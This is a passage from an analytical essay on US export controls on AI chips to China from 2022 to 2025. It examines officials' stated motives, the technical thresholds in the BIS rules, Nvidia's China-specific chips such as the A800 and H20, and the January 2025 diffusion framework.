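On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the controls came out, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan 2022) gave the clearest public statement of the thinking behind them. Most of the speech, delivered at a technology summit in Washington, dealt with investment, skilled immigration and alliances, but a short passage covered export controls. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this was no longer enough.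 Because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were "foundational", he said, the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. A two-generation rule lets China buy chips a quarter as fast as the best American ones. The limit rises with each new generation, so the best American chip is always four times as fast as the best one China can buy. If the limit stays fixed, that ratio doubles with every new generation and reaches 32 after three. Only eighteen months earlier, the NSCAI had recommended making the two-generation gap official, so Sullivan was also going well beyond the commission where some of his staff had worked.

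Sullivan gave broad reasons for seeking an open-ended lead and did not mention AGI, although such a lead would also make sense if the first country to reach AGI gained a decisive advantage. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most "over the coming decade", and within computing he listed AI after microelectronics and quantum information systems. He credited advances in computing with scientific discoveries, economic growth and the modernisation of armed forces.

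That omission is weak evidence, because a national security adviser who privately expected AGI by 2028 would have had good reasons not to say so in 2022, such as the risk of sounding eccentric. The ten-year horizon and AI's modest place in the list are somewhat better evidence, because Sullivan could have singled out AI without mentioning AGI.

Sullivan then turned to the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He presented this as evidence that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries and, over time, degrading their armed forces. He said nothing about lifting controls in return for concessions. If the Christmas party story is right, his team had planned to use the main legal tool against China first, so the China plan cannot have come from the experience with Russia.

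In his July 2021 speech, by contrast, he had described a contest between democracy and autocracy, and AI appeared mainly as a means of surveillance, in a passage on China's camera networks and facial recognition. By September 2022 he was treating the size of the American lead as an aim in itself. Both speeches predate ChatGPT, so its release can't have influenced them.

Sullivan also described the policy as "a small yard" with "a high fence". He told The Wire China in 2026 that the yard was small because it held only a few high-end technologies, and the fence was high because the restrictions on those were strict. China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and consumer electronics. On this reading, the description is consistent with seeking a lead "as large as possible", because that aim applied to a short list of technologies and not to the Chinese economy as a whole.

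### What officials say they believed

McGuire, who has given the fullest account, told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that in 2021 and 2022 the administration had "a theory" that the scaling laws would hold. On this theory, AI would improve exponentially, so a system that looked mediocre might soon be extremely good, and compute would become increasingly important. He said this could affect military logistics and battlefield decisions and give an advantage in cyber operations, and he spoke of models that might think as well as humans at niche tasks, "let alone at every task". Some of his colleagues were completely convinced that scaling would continue, while McGuire thought he might have been among those who considered it a strong possibility but not guaranteed. He said they agreed that the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what".

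If McGuire is right about that, the decision to impose the controls reveals almost nothing about how likely officials thought rapid AI progress was. Let p be the probability that scaling continues, G the gain from the controls if it does, g the smaller gain if it doesn't, and c their cost. The controls are worth imposing if

p × G + (1 − p) × g > c

If g alone is larger than c, the condition holds even when p is zero. In that case, even someone who thought the scaling laws were nonsense should have supported the controls, to keep fast computers away from weapons designers.

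But McGuire's claim is open to doubt, because the drawbacks of the controls included lost sales, friction with allies and a stronger incentive for China to build its own industry. Suppose we score these drawbacks at 3, the military gain without much AI progress at 2, and the gain with it at 12. The controls would then be worthwhile only if p, the probability of rapid progress, was above 10 per cent. Even on these less favourable assumptions, officials could justify the controls without expecting rapid progress, as long as they took the possibility seriously.

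Buchanan made a similar argument to ChinaTalk. He said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the administration had justified them with nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips before even considering very powerful AI. This describes how officials justified the policy, which can differ from why they wanted it. Elsewhere in the interview, he said the small group had brought its conviction about computing power to the White House but could not yet prove it to anyone in 2021.

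In March 2026, Sullivan told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything" and that computing power was central to an advantage in AI. He wanted a lead in compute to help the United States keep a lead in AI, "particularly for national security applications". He did not mention AGI or say how soon he had expected the transformation.

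The historian Chris Miller, an outside observer, agrees with these accounts. In a passage MacCarthy quotes at Brookings, he traced the controls to a belief within the National Security Council that AI progress would come from better chips, which he called "the real cause". Miller was writing about scaling laws, but MacCarthy suggests that the administration may have had a race to superintelligence in mind when it acted in 2022. MacCarthy himself says the conversation turned to superintelligence with the release of ChatGPT, after the controls were in place.

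Only The Verge reports that the White House considered AGI itself in 2022. Sullivan assembled a planning exercise in the Situation Room that year on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The phrase is the reporter's, and the results are classified. The Verge gives no month, so the exercise may have taken place after the October rule. Governments also plan for events that they hope or expect will never happen. That autumn the same White House ran exercises on a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, which intelligence officials gave even odds only if Russian lines collapsed. At most, the AI exercise suggests that senior officials thought AGI was worth planning for, which was still unusual for a government in 2022.

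### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly all this testimony comes from people who designed the controls. They gave it in 2025 or 2026, after AI had advanced much as they say they predicted, so they may remember being more certain than they were. They were also defending the policy while the Trump administration loosened it, and some now work for employers with a stake in it. Chhabra, for example, runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

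Former officials have an incentive to exaggerate how confident they were about scaling, which makes them look far-sighted, and to play down any part AGI had in their thinking, so that the controls look sound whatever happens to AI. Buchanan's statement that the controls didn't need AGI may be sincere, but he would be expected to say the same if some of his colleagues had been thinking about AGI all along.

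There is evidence from before the controls that the group thought scaling was important. Buchanan published his argument about computing power in 2020, and the CSET reports recommended controls on chips before their authors could impose them. There is no comparable evidence from 2021 or 2022 that the group expected AGI within a few years.

The two beliefs are easy to confuse because people who hold one often hold the other. A scaling law only concerns prediction error, which falls slowly as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05 in the simple formula, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If the compute for the largest training runs doubled every ten months, the rate that Rasser and Wolf cited in 2022, that would take nearly 17 years. This is not a forecast of AGI, since nobody knew how small the error would have to be. An official in 2022 who expected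 AGI by 2027 also had to assume that modest reductions in error would produce very large gains in ability. To believe in a closing window, the official had to assume as well that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage.

McGuire seems to have partly shared the AGI-race view, since he speaks of rapid, exponential gains in ability and of the great value of being far ahead. The technology-lead explanation is compatible with these beliefs but does not require them. Most likely, a belief in scaling led a few White House staff to single out AI chips, and concern about China's military was enough to persuade colleagues who did not share that belief. Some of the staff may well have also thought AGI was close. None of these accounts attributes a view on scaling or AGI to Biden, who made the decision.

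## The October 2022 rule

BIS's rule of 7 October 2022 covered AI chips, supercomputers and chip factories. The limits on chipmaking tools applied at once, the restrictions on American help for Chinese factories began on 12 October, and the limits on chips and supercomputers followed on 21 October. The government had already restricted Nvidia's best chips by letter in August, so the later date for chips doesn't necessarily mean that officials cared more about factories than about AI.

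### The chip limit

In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to ordinary memory. It also had to reach a processing score of 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

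The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. If halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed, its score stays the same. Exporters had to use the highest score the chip could reach at any bit length.

NVIDIA (2021) lists the A100's speeds in its data sheet, and the scores follow from them:

| Arithmetic on the A100 | Trillion operations a second | Score |
|---|---|---|
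| 8-bit | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit | 19.5 | 1,248 |

The A100 was thus 4 per cent over the processing limit, and its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The limits were deliberately set close to the A100's specifications. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes a filing in which Nvidia described the thresholds in the August letter as "roughly equivalent to the A100". Nvidia's older V100, with a 300-gigabyte link, fell below the limit. AMD needed a licence to sell its MI250 in China but believed that its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

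BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer was. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* pointed out that even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer get the chips.

### Supercomputers, factories and engineers

BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 5,100 A100s running at their top 64-bit speed would be enough. A seller that knew its chips were going into such a machine in China needed a licence even if the chips were below the chip limit.

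For factories, BIS set a separate limit for each type of chip:

| Type of chip | What it does | Factories affected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculates | 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or any with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM | Holds data while a computer works | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND flash | Stores data long term | 128 layers or more |

Lower nanometre figures mean more advanced chips, and non-planar transistors are the raised kind the industry adopted at around 16 nanometres. Shipping anything covered by American export law to a Chinese factory past any of these limits required a licence, even if the equipment was old and simple. BIS also restricted exports of certain advanced tools to all of China, along with parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own tools. It judged licence applications for factories in China owned by American and allied companies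 case by case.

SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to shut down that production line, which goes well beyond the old policy of staying two generations ahead of China.

The rule also restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies. They now needed a licence to ship equipment to the advanced factories, arrange such shipments or service the equipment, even when it was foreign-made and outside American export law. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said at an event held by the think tank CNAS (2022) that the aim was to stop Americans from calibrating tools on advanced production lines. Chipmaking machines need constant repairs and adjustment, so the restriction could hurt even a factory that already had all its equipment.

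BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centres and the National University of Defense Technology, but also SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which sell facial recognition.

### Stated reasons and the chips caught

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that China's armed forces and police use fast computers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and logistics, operate autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and monitor citizens. It described AI as a means to these ends and noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not cite AGI as a reason for the rule.

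The rule emphasizes nuclear weapons and missiles partly for legal reasons. The 2018 export control act lets the government control what Americans do in connection with a short list of dangers, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS used this power to keep American engineers out of advanced Chinese chip factories, so it had to connect advanced chips with something on the list. An official worried mainly about AGI would have had to write much the same justification.

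The chip limit is rather poorly suited to restricting chips for weapons design. Physical simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors build up over many steps, while AI training works well with 16-bit numbers. The A100 needed a licence because of its speed at the arithmetic used in AI. Its 64-bit score is only about a quarter of the 4,800 limit, so a chip that did only 64-bit arithmetic could do it nearly four times as fast as the A100 before reaching the limit.

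The link-speed condition also suggests that the rule was aimed at AI. Chips training a large model need to swap hundreds of gigabytes a second with each other, which a processor in a missile or a radar jammer rarely needs to do. CSIS wrote that the White House was trying to limit only chips designed for data centres and supercomputers, and that China could still buy powerful chips for game consoles.

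The supercomputer provision fits the weapons argument, since BIS wrote it partly in terms of 64-bit speed. That provision and the 28 listings might have seemed sufficient if simulations had been the only concern, but narrow bans had failed before. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology in 2015, but the university kept getting them through shell companies. That history could justify a ban on all Chinese buyers without any reference to AGI, though it doesn't explain why BIS chose a measure on which AI chips score so highly.

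### The A800 and H800

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, compared a distributor's specifications for the A800 with those of the A100 and found that the link speed had dropped from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100, so its processing score was still 4,992. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so the A800, which met only the one on processing, didn't need one.

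Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, which mattered because BIS had also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher link speed. The A800 went into production in a quarter that ended in October, so Nvidia had almost certainly started work on it before the rule appeared. The company already knew about both conditions from the August letter.

The H800, a version of the more powerful H100, followed in March 2023. A Chinese industry source quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023) said the H800's link ran at about half the H100's speed, which would be around 450 gigabytes a second. CSIS's later guide to the controls gives 300 gigabytes a second, and both figures are below the limit. The technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks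 flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

Suppose a training job takes 100 hours on A100s, which spend 80 hours calculating and 20 waiting for data from one another. At two-thirds of the link speed, the waiting takes 30 hours and the whole job takes 110. A buyer could make up most of the difference with about 10 per cent more chips. If the A100s had spent half of the original 100 hours waiting, the job would take 125 hours at the lower speed, so the slowdown depends heavily on how engineers divide the work. The test was also weak because the fast link joins at most 16 A100s within a single server, according to Nvidia's data sheet. Larger clusters connect their servers through slower networks, which Nvidia did not have to change.

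CSIS's later guide treats the link-speed condition as a mistake. In its account, BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far a developer could get with many slower chips. Perhaps some officials also wanted Nvidia to keep a product it could sell in China. But BIS banned both chips a year later, which fits a mistake better than a deliberate concession.

### What stayed open

A Chinese company could rent controlled chips abroad, and it could also own the foreign data centre, because the limits depended on where the chips were going and not on who owned the buyer. CSIS noticed this within days and warned that a Chinese cloud company could order more chips than it needed for its foreign sites and smuggle the surplus into China.

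Owners of chips already in China could keep using them, and BIS kept the licence exceptions for repairs and software updates on lawfully exported equipment. The new requirements also did not apply to "deemed exports", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so a Chinese engineer could keep working on AI chips in California without a new licence.

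The factory controls had a large gap because the Netherlands and Japan had not yet restricted their own toolmakers. Chinese factories had also been stockpiling equipment because they expected tighter controls. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well past the 14-nanometre limit. SMIC had made it with older deep ultraviolet machines, by printing each complex pattern as several simpler ones.

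### The cost of acting first

Nvidia warned in August 2022 that it could lose up to $400 million of sales in a single quarter. That would be $1.6 billion over a full year, or about 6 per cent of its roughly $27 billion revenue in the previous financial year. The actual loss that quarter was much smaller. Nvidia told investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost sales, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. But officials could not have been sure that would happen when they acted, so the projected loss is a better guide to the cost they accepted.

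BIS also tried to limit the damage by letting companies from most other countries continue, until April 2023, to assemble and test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

The more serious risk was that foreign toolmakers would take the sales that American ones gave up. BIS said it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but Just Security observed that none of them announced matching controls. The day before the rule came out, a senior official admitted that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us" and might harm American technological leadership, according to a news report carried by Prasashan. BIS went ahead because it felt national security required the rule at that time, according to JD Supra.

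A Bureau of Industry and Security briefing (2022) mentioned a plan to propose the same technical limits in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinates export controls. The plan was unlikely to work because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Direct talks with the Netherlands and Japan had better prospects. JD Supra reported that Estevez was confident of a deal soon. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* called early predictions of how quickly Washington could get agreements "wildly optimistic".

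In late January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with the United States to restrict exports by their chip toolmakers. The three governments did not publish the terms. In March, the Netherlands announced limits on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan announced limits on 23 kinds of equipment. Both countries' limits took effect that summer or later, so Chinese factories had most of a year after the American rule to buy the equipment.

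China's foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises", according to the American Institute of Physics. In 2022 China did not respond with the rare earth cut-off that Sullivan's team had considered. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted a slower response, in which Beijing would redouble its efforts to make its own chips.

### What the design suggests about motive

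The rule is hard to explain as preparation for a bargain, because BIS offered China no terms for lifting the chip limit. The closest it came was a companion rule issued the same day, which let BIS move Chinese companies to the Entity List if Beijing kept blocking American inspections. Beijing could avoid this by allowing the inspections, but that condition was meant to help enforce the controls and had nothing to do with tariffs or minerals.

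The market-share explanation fits the rule a little better, because the two-part test left Nvidia plenty to sell. But CSIS reported that the administration intended to keep the limit fixed as technology advanced. A government trying to protect sales would have raised the limit with each generation of chips.

Some of the details favour the technology-lead explanation over the closing-window one. NAND flash stores data in phones and data centres, and a shortage of advanced NAND would do little to stop a lab from training a large model, so someone worried only about a race to AGI would have had little reason to restrict it. The limits on parts for Chinese toolmakers would also take years to affect AI, yet BIS did not restrict the rental of chips, which could supply a Chinese lab immediately. However, export law may have been a poor tool for stopping rentals, since the chips do not cross a border.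 Officials who expected AGI within a few years could also still have wanted the slower controls in case they were wrong.

The choice of measure is better evidence than any stated reason that officials were thinking about large AI models. CSIS took the rule as a sign that the administration believed in AI's "transformative potential", which seems right. But an official who expected AI to transform armies over fifteen years could have chosen the same chip limit as one who expected AGI in five years.

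## The tightening of October 2023 to December 2024

On 17 October 2023, BIS moved to stop sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had given slower chip-to-chip links to stay outside the 2022 rule. Over the next fifteen months it also restricted memory chips, more chipmaking tools, and factories that make chips designed by other companies. But throughout that time it let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next few years would decide who led in AI.

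### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so slowing a chip's links no longer helped. It kept the processing limit of 4,800 but renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets usually count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula multiplies by 2. TPP is therefore normally the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, taken at whichever bit length gives the highest result, as in 2022. In the text of the chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still says in one reply to public comments that it kept the link-speed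 test, but the new limits don't include one.

The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so it now needed a licence. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100, which gave it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

With TPP as the only test, Nvidia could have sold China smaller chips in larger numbers. BIS therefore added another measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

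The area includes only processor silicon made with non-planar transistors, so a company can't lower the density by putting memory beside the processor. Rhodium Group's *All In* gives the A100's area as 826 square millimetres, which makes its density 6.04 (4,992 ÷ 826). BIS set the limit just below that, at 5.92.

If an A100 were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would be 6.04. Quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248, would not need one because the density test starts at a TPP of 1,600, but a buyer would have to connect four times as many.

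For data-centre chips going to China, the rule had three tiers:

| Treatment | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| No requirement under this rule | Anything below these limits |

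Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, and faster ones needed only the notice.

BIS also closed some loopholes in the 2022 rule. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence for restricted chips wherever it took delivery, including at its own data centres abroad. BIS extended the controls to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, though it expected to approve sales to most of them. BIS also put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List and widened its limits on lithography machines to cover an ASML model two generations older than the oldest one the Dutch restricted. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign cloud providers, and BIS asked for comments on how to deal with that.

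BIS wrote more about large AI models in the 2023 rule than in the 2022 one. It said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and warned that rivals could use them to train "frontier AI models". But the dangers it listed were still military, such as autonomous combat systems, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks.

### The H20

Nvidia adapted within weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November that the company already had samples of the H20 and two other chips for China. Patel and his colleagues had thought the new rule closed every conceivable loophole.

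The specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* show how closely Nvidia designed the H20 to the limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres according to FPSBench's *NVIDIA H100 SXM5 94 GB*. The H20's density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which matches the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The H100's density is 19.4. Nvidia lowered the H20's density by keeping the large H100 chip with far fewer working cores, since BIS includes idle silicon in the chip's area.

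The H20 didn't require notice to BIS because its TPP was 1.3 per cent below 2,400 and its density was below the 3.2 threshold for slower chips. The rules also no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could give the chip fast links. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* lists them at 900 gigabytes a second, against 400 for the A800.

The H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training, because the H100 calculates 6.7 times as fast. But the H20 could be better for running a finished model, because it had 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second.

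Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, a word or part of a word, the chip has to read every weight from memory and do about two operations with each. The comparison below gives the H100 a memory speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, the CSIS figure for modern high-bandwidth memory:

| Time per token | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
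| Calculating | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

The chip can calculate while it reads the weights, so the slower task determines its speed, and the H20 is about 19 per cent faster than the H100. Patel and colleagues put its advantage at over 20 per cent. A chip serving many users reads the weights once for the whole group but has to calculate separately for each request. In this example, the H100 matches the H20 at around 44 simultaneous requests and is faster above that. Consistent with this, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 has a shorter delay between tokens at "low batch sizes", meaning few requests at a time.

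BIS had designed its limits around training. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that by 2025 the distinction between training models and running them had partly broken down. Developers were running models to write training data for other models and to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Newer models also gave better answers when they used more computing power on each question.

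Wccftech reports that Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024, at about $12,000 a chip. IFP estimated that the company made at least a million H20s in about a year, which at that price would be worth roughly $12 billion. Sales remained legal until the Trump administration stopped them in April 2025, a decision it reversed that summer.

In December 2023, Raimondo threatened to control a redesigned chip "the very next day". Nvidia had already responded to the new rule with three more designs, as Martin (2023) pointed out in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*. In March 2024, a month after H20 orders opened, Raimondo promised to "do whatever it takes" to keep advanced chips from China, according to Calonzo and Heijmans (2024) in *U.S. will ‘do whatever it takes’ to curb China’s access*, but BIS did not stop the H20.

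### The argument over the limit

The Commerce Department had wanted a looser limit than the one BIS published. Four former officials told The Wire China that the government had argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. According to one person, Commerce proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House rejected it. Such a chip would have had about twice the H20's TPP. Raimondo did support extending the controls to more countries and other tightening measures.

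The claim about the A800 rests on one anonymous source, and Raimondo did not comment, but it is plausible because Commerce has a duty to help exporters. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting individual companies' commercial interests before national security. If the account is right, someone in the Biden administration lost an internal argument after making roughly the case that the market-share explanation predicts.

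Near the end of her term, Raimondo played down the controls. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she said in *Raimondo* (Ward and Fitch, 2024), an interview published on 23 December 2024. She said that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme of support for American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls". Three weeks earlier, when announcing new controls, she had claimed that no administration had been tougher in using them against China's military modernisation.

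She had put it more mildly earlier that month in Breaking Defense's *Trump's threat to abandon CHIPS Act horrific idea, Raimondo says* (2024), saying that holding China back mattered, "but it's just a speed bump", and that the United States would have to win by running faster. She was defending her subsidy programme against an incoming president who had talked of scrapping it, so she had a reason to rank it above the controls.

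Even so, the remark suggests that she expected a long competition. A speed bump that delayed China by a year could decide the outcome if AGI was three years away and the first country to reach it gained a decisive lead, but it would matter much less over twenty years of industrial rivalry. Raimondo's later comments also suggest that she had a long competition in mind. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, she recalled always telling Biden that "we want the world to run on American AI rails", with controls limited to the most sophisticated chips and the machines that make them. That is close to the definition of victory that David Sacks gave under Trump.

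### Memory, tools and 140 new listings

The 2022 and 2023 rules left Chinese companies free to buy most high-bandwidth memory. Huawei bought it from foreign suppliers, notably Samsung, for its Ascend AI chips. This was a large gap, since memory accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate by Dylan Patel reported by CSIS.

On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted memory using another ratio:

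memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory package in square millimetres

CSIS gives the limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A 100-square-millimetre stack that delivers 400 gigabytes a second reaches 4.0, so a seller needs a licence and should expect a refusal. At 300 gigabytes a second, the stack reaches 3.0, and the seller can ship it directly to a customer who won't use it for AI. The limit falls between HBM2, which dates from 2016, and the next version, HBM2E, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover the two South Korean producers.

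The plan had leaked almost six months earlier. IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of memory. BIS had given no advance notice of its earlier rules, citing the risk of such stockpiling. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Patel and the CSIS analyst Gregory Allen discussed whether stockpiling had already made the new rules partly obsolete.

BIS restricted memory sold on its own but not memory attached to a processor. Samsung could no longer sell Huawei HBM2E, while Nvidia could still sell Huawei's potential customers an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM3, a newer and faster type. This had some logic, because nobody can detach the H20's memory and put it on a Chinese chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave the package two aims, slowing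 China's development of AI that could change warfare and impairing its domestic chip industry. Allowing H20 sales worked against the first aim but was compatible with the second, and may even have helped it by taking customers from Huawei.

Much of the rest of the package concerned factories. BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools if they contained any chip made with American equipment, which in practice could mean any modern tool. Countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt. According to CSIS, officials wanted to stop American and allied firms from supplying China through factories in places like Malaysia, and didn't expect Chinese toolmakers to obey.

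BIS also added 140 entries to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, and imposed especially strict restrictions on 16 organisations linked to Huawei. In a letter, the House Select Committee on China (2024) welcomed the listing of "some" Huawei plants, which it had requested earlier that year. Other changes addressed workarounds to the older rules. SMIC, for example, had joined an advanced factory to an older one with an automated overhead track that could carry silicon wafers between them. Suppliers could legally equip the older factory even though the two worked as one. BIS now told suppliers to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

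### TSMC's chips for Huawei

In October 2024, news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made AI chips for Huawei. SMIC could make Huawei's phone processors, but large AI chips are much harder to produce on its older machines. Rhodium illustrates this with a silicon wafer that has 20 random defects. A wafer of 600 phone processors would still yield 580 that work (97 per cent), but a wafer of 66 chips the size of an A100 would yield only 46 (70 per cent).

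IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million processor dies from TSMC, enough for around a million of its Ascend 910C chips. TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more. This was a failure of enforcement, because the sales broke existing rules, unlike Nvidia's sales of the A800 and H20.

In October 2023 BIS gave chip factories a list of warning signs to help them recognise restricted designs. In January 2025 it replaced this approach with the stricter foundry due diligence rule. Factories now had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had specific grounds to think otherwise, such as assurances from a designer or packaging company that BIS trusted. IFP expected the rule to stop Huawei from using shell companies in this way again.

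The silicon diverted to Huawei may still have mattered less than the chips Nvidia was selling legally. IFP cites a report that the 910C runs models at about 60 per cent of the H100's speed, so a million 910Cs would equal about 600,000 H100s for running models. A million H20s, each 20 per cent faster than an H100, would equal 1.2 million. This comparison favours the H20, because its advantage disappears when it handles many requests at once, but it suggests that the supply BIS still allowed was at least as important as the one Huawei had obtained illegally.

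### Urgency and delay

Rhodium thought BIS had adapted unusually quickly for a regulator when it rewrote the 2022 limits within a year. The administration also kept tightening the controls after China retaliated with a partial ban on Micron's products and limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. If it had seen the controls as bargaining assets, it would probably have offered to relax some of them in return for the metals. It also overruled Commerce on the A800, which counts against the market-share explanation for the administration as a whole, though Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 despite the limits.

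The delays are harder to explain if officials believed they had little time to act. Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months and the A800 for about a year. High-bandwidth memory stayed mostly unrestricted for 26 months after the first rule. Slow procedure explains part of the delay. BIS had to agree complicated rules with other departments and negotiate with allies, and it had only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

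The government could have stopped sales of the H20 with a letter at any time after November 2023, when the chip's specifications became public, so procedure doesn't explain why it stayed on sale. The government had used letters to stop sales of the A100 and H100 in August 2022. On 23 October 2023 it told Nvidia to stop exporting the H800 immediately, more than three weeks before the new rule took effect.

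Officials may not have realised at first how much the H20 mattered. IFP said in April 2025 that the importance of such chips for frontier AI had been apparent to researchers for almost a year. Officials can therefore be excused for not acting in early 2024, but not in December, when BIS itself called high-bandwidth memory critical to both training and running AI at scale. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model that does much of its computation while answering.

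In December 2024 BIS restricted more factory tools but still allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Chinese labs could install immediately. That choice fits the technology-lead explanation better than the closing-window explanation, although some of the officials who overruled Commerce in 2023 may also have wanted to stop H20 sales and lost that argument.

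## The diffusion framework of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion framework. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and capped how much computing power most countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy. It also put trained AI models under export control for the first time. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January.

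### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement applied to the chips whose export to China BIS already refused by default under its 2023 limits. BIS would treat an order according to where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

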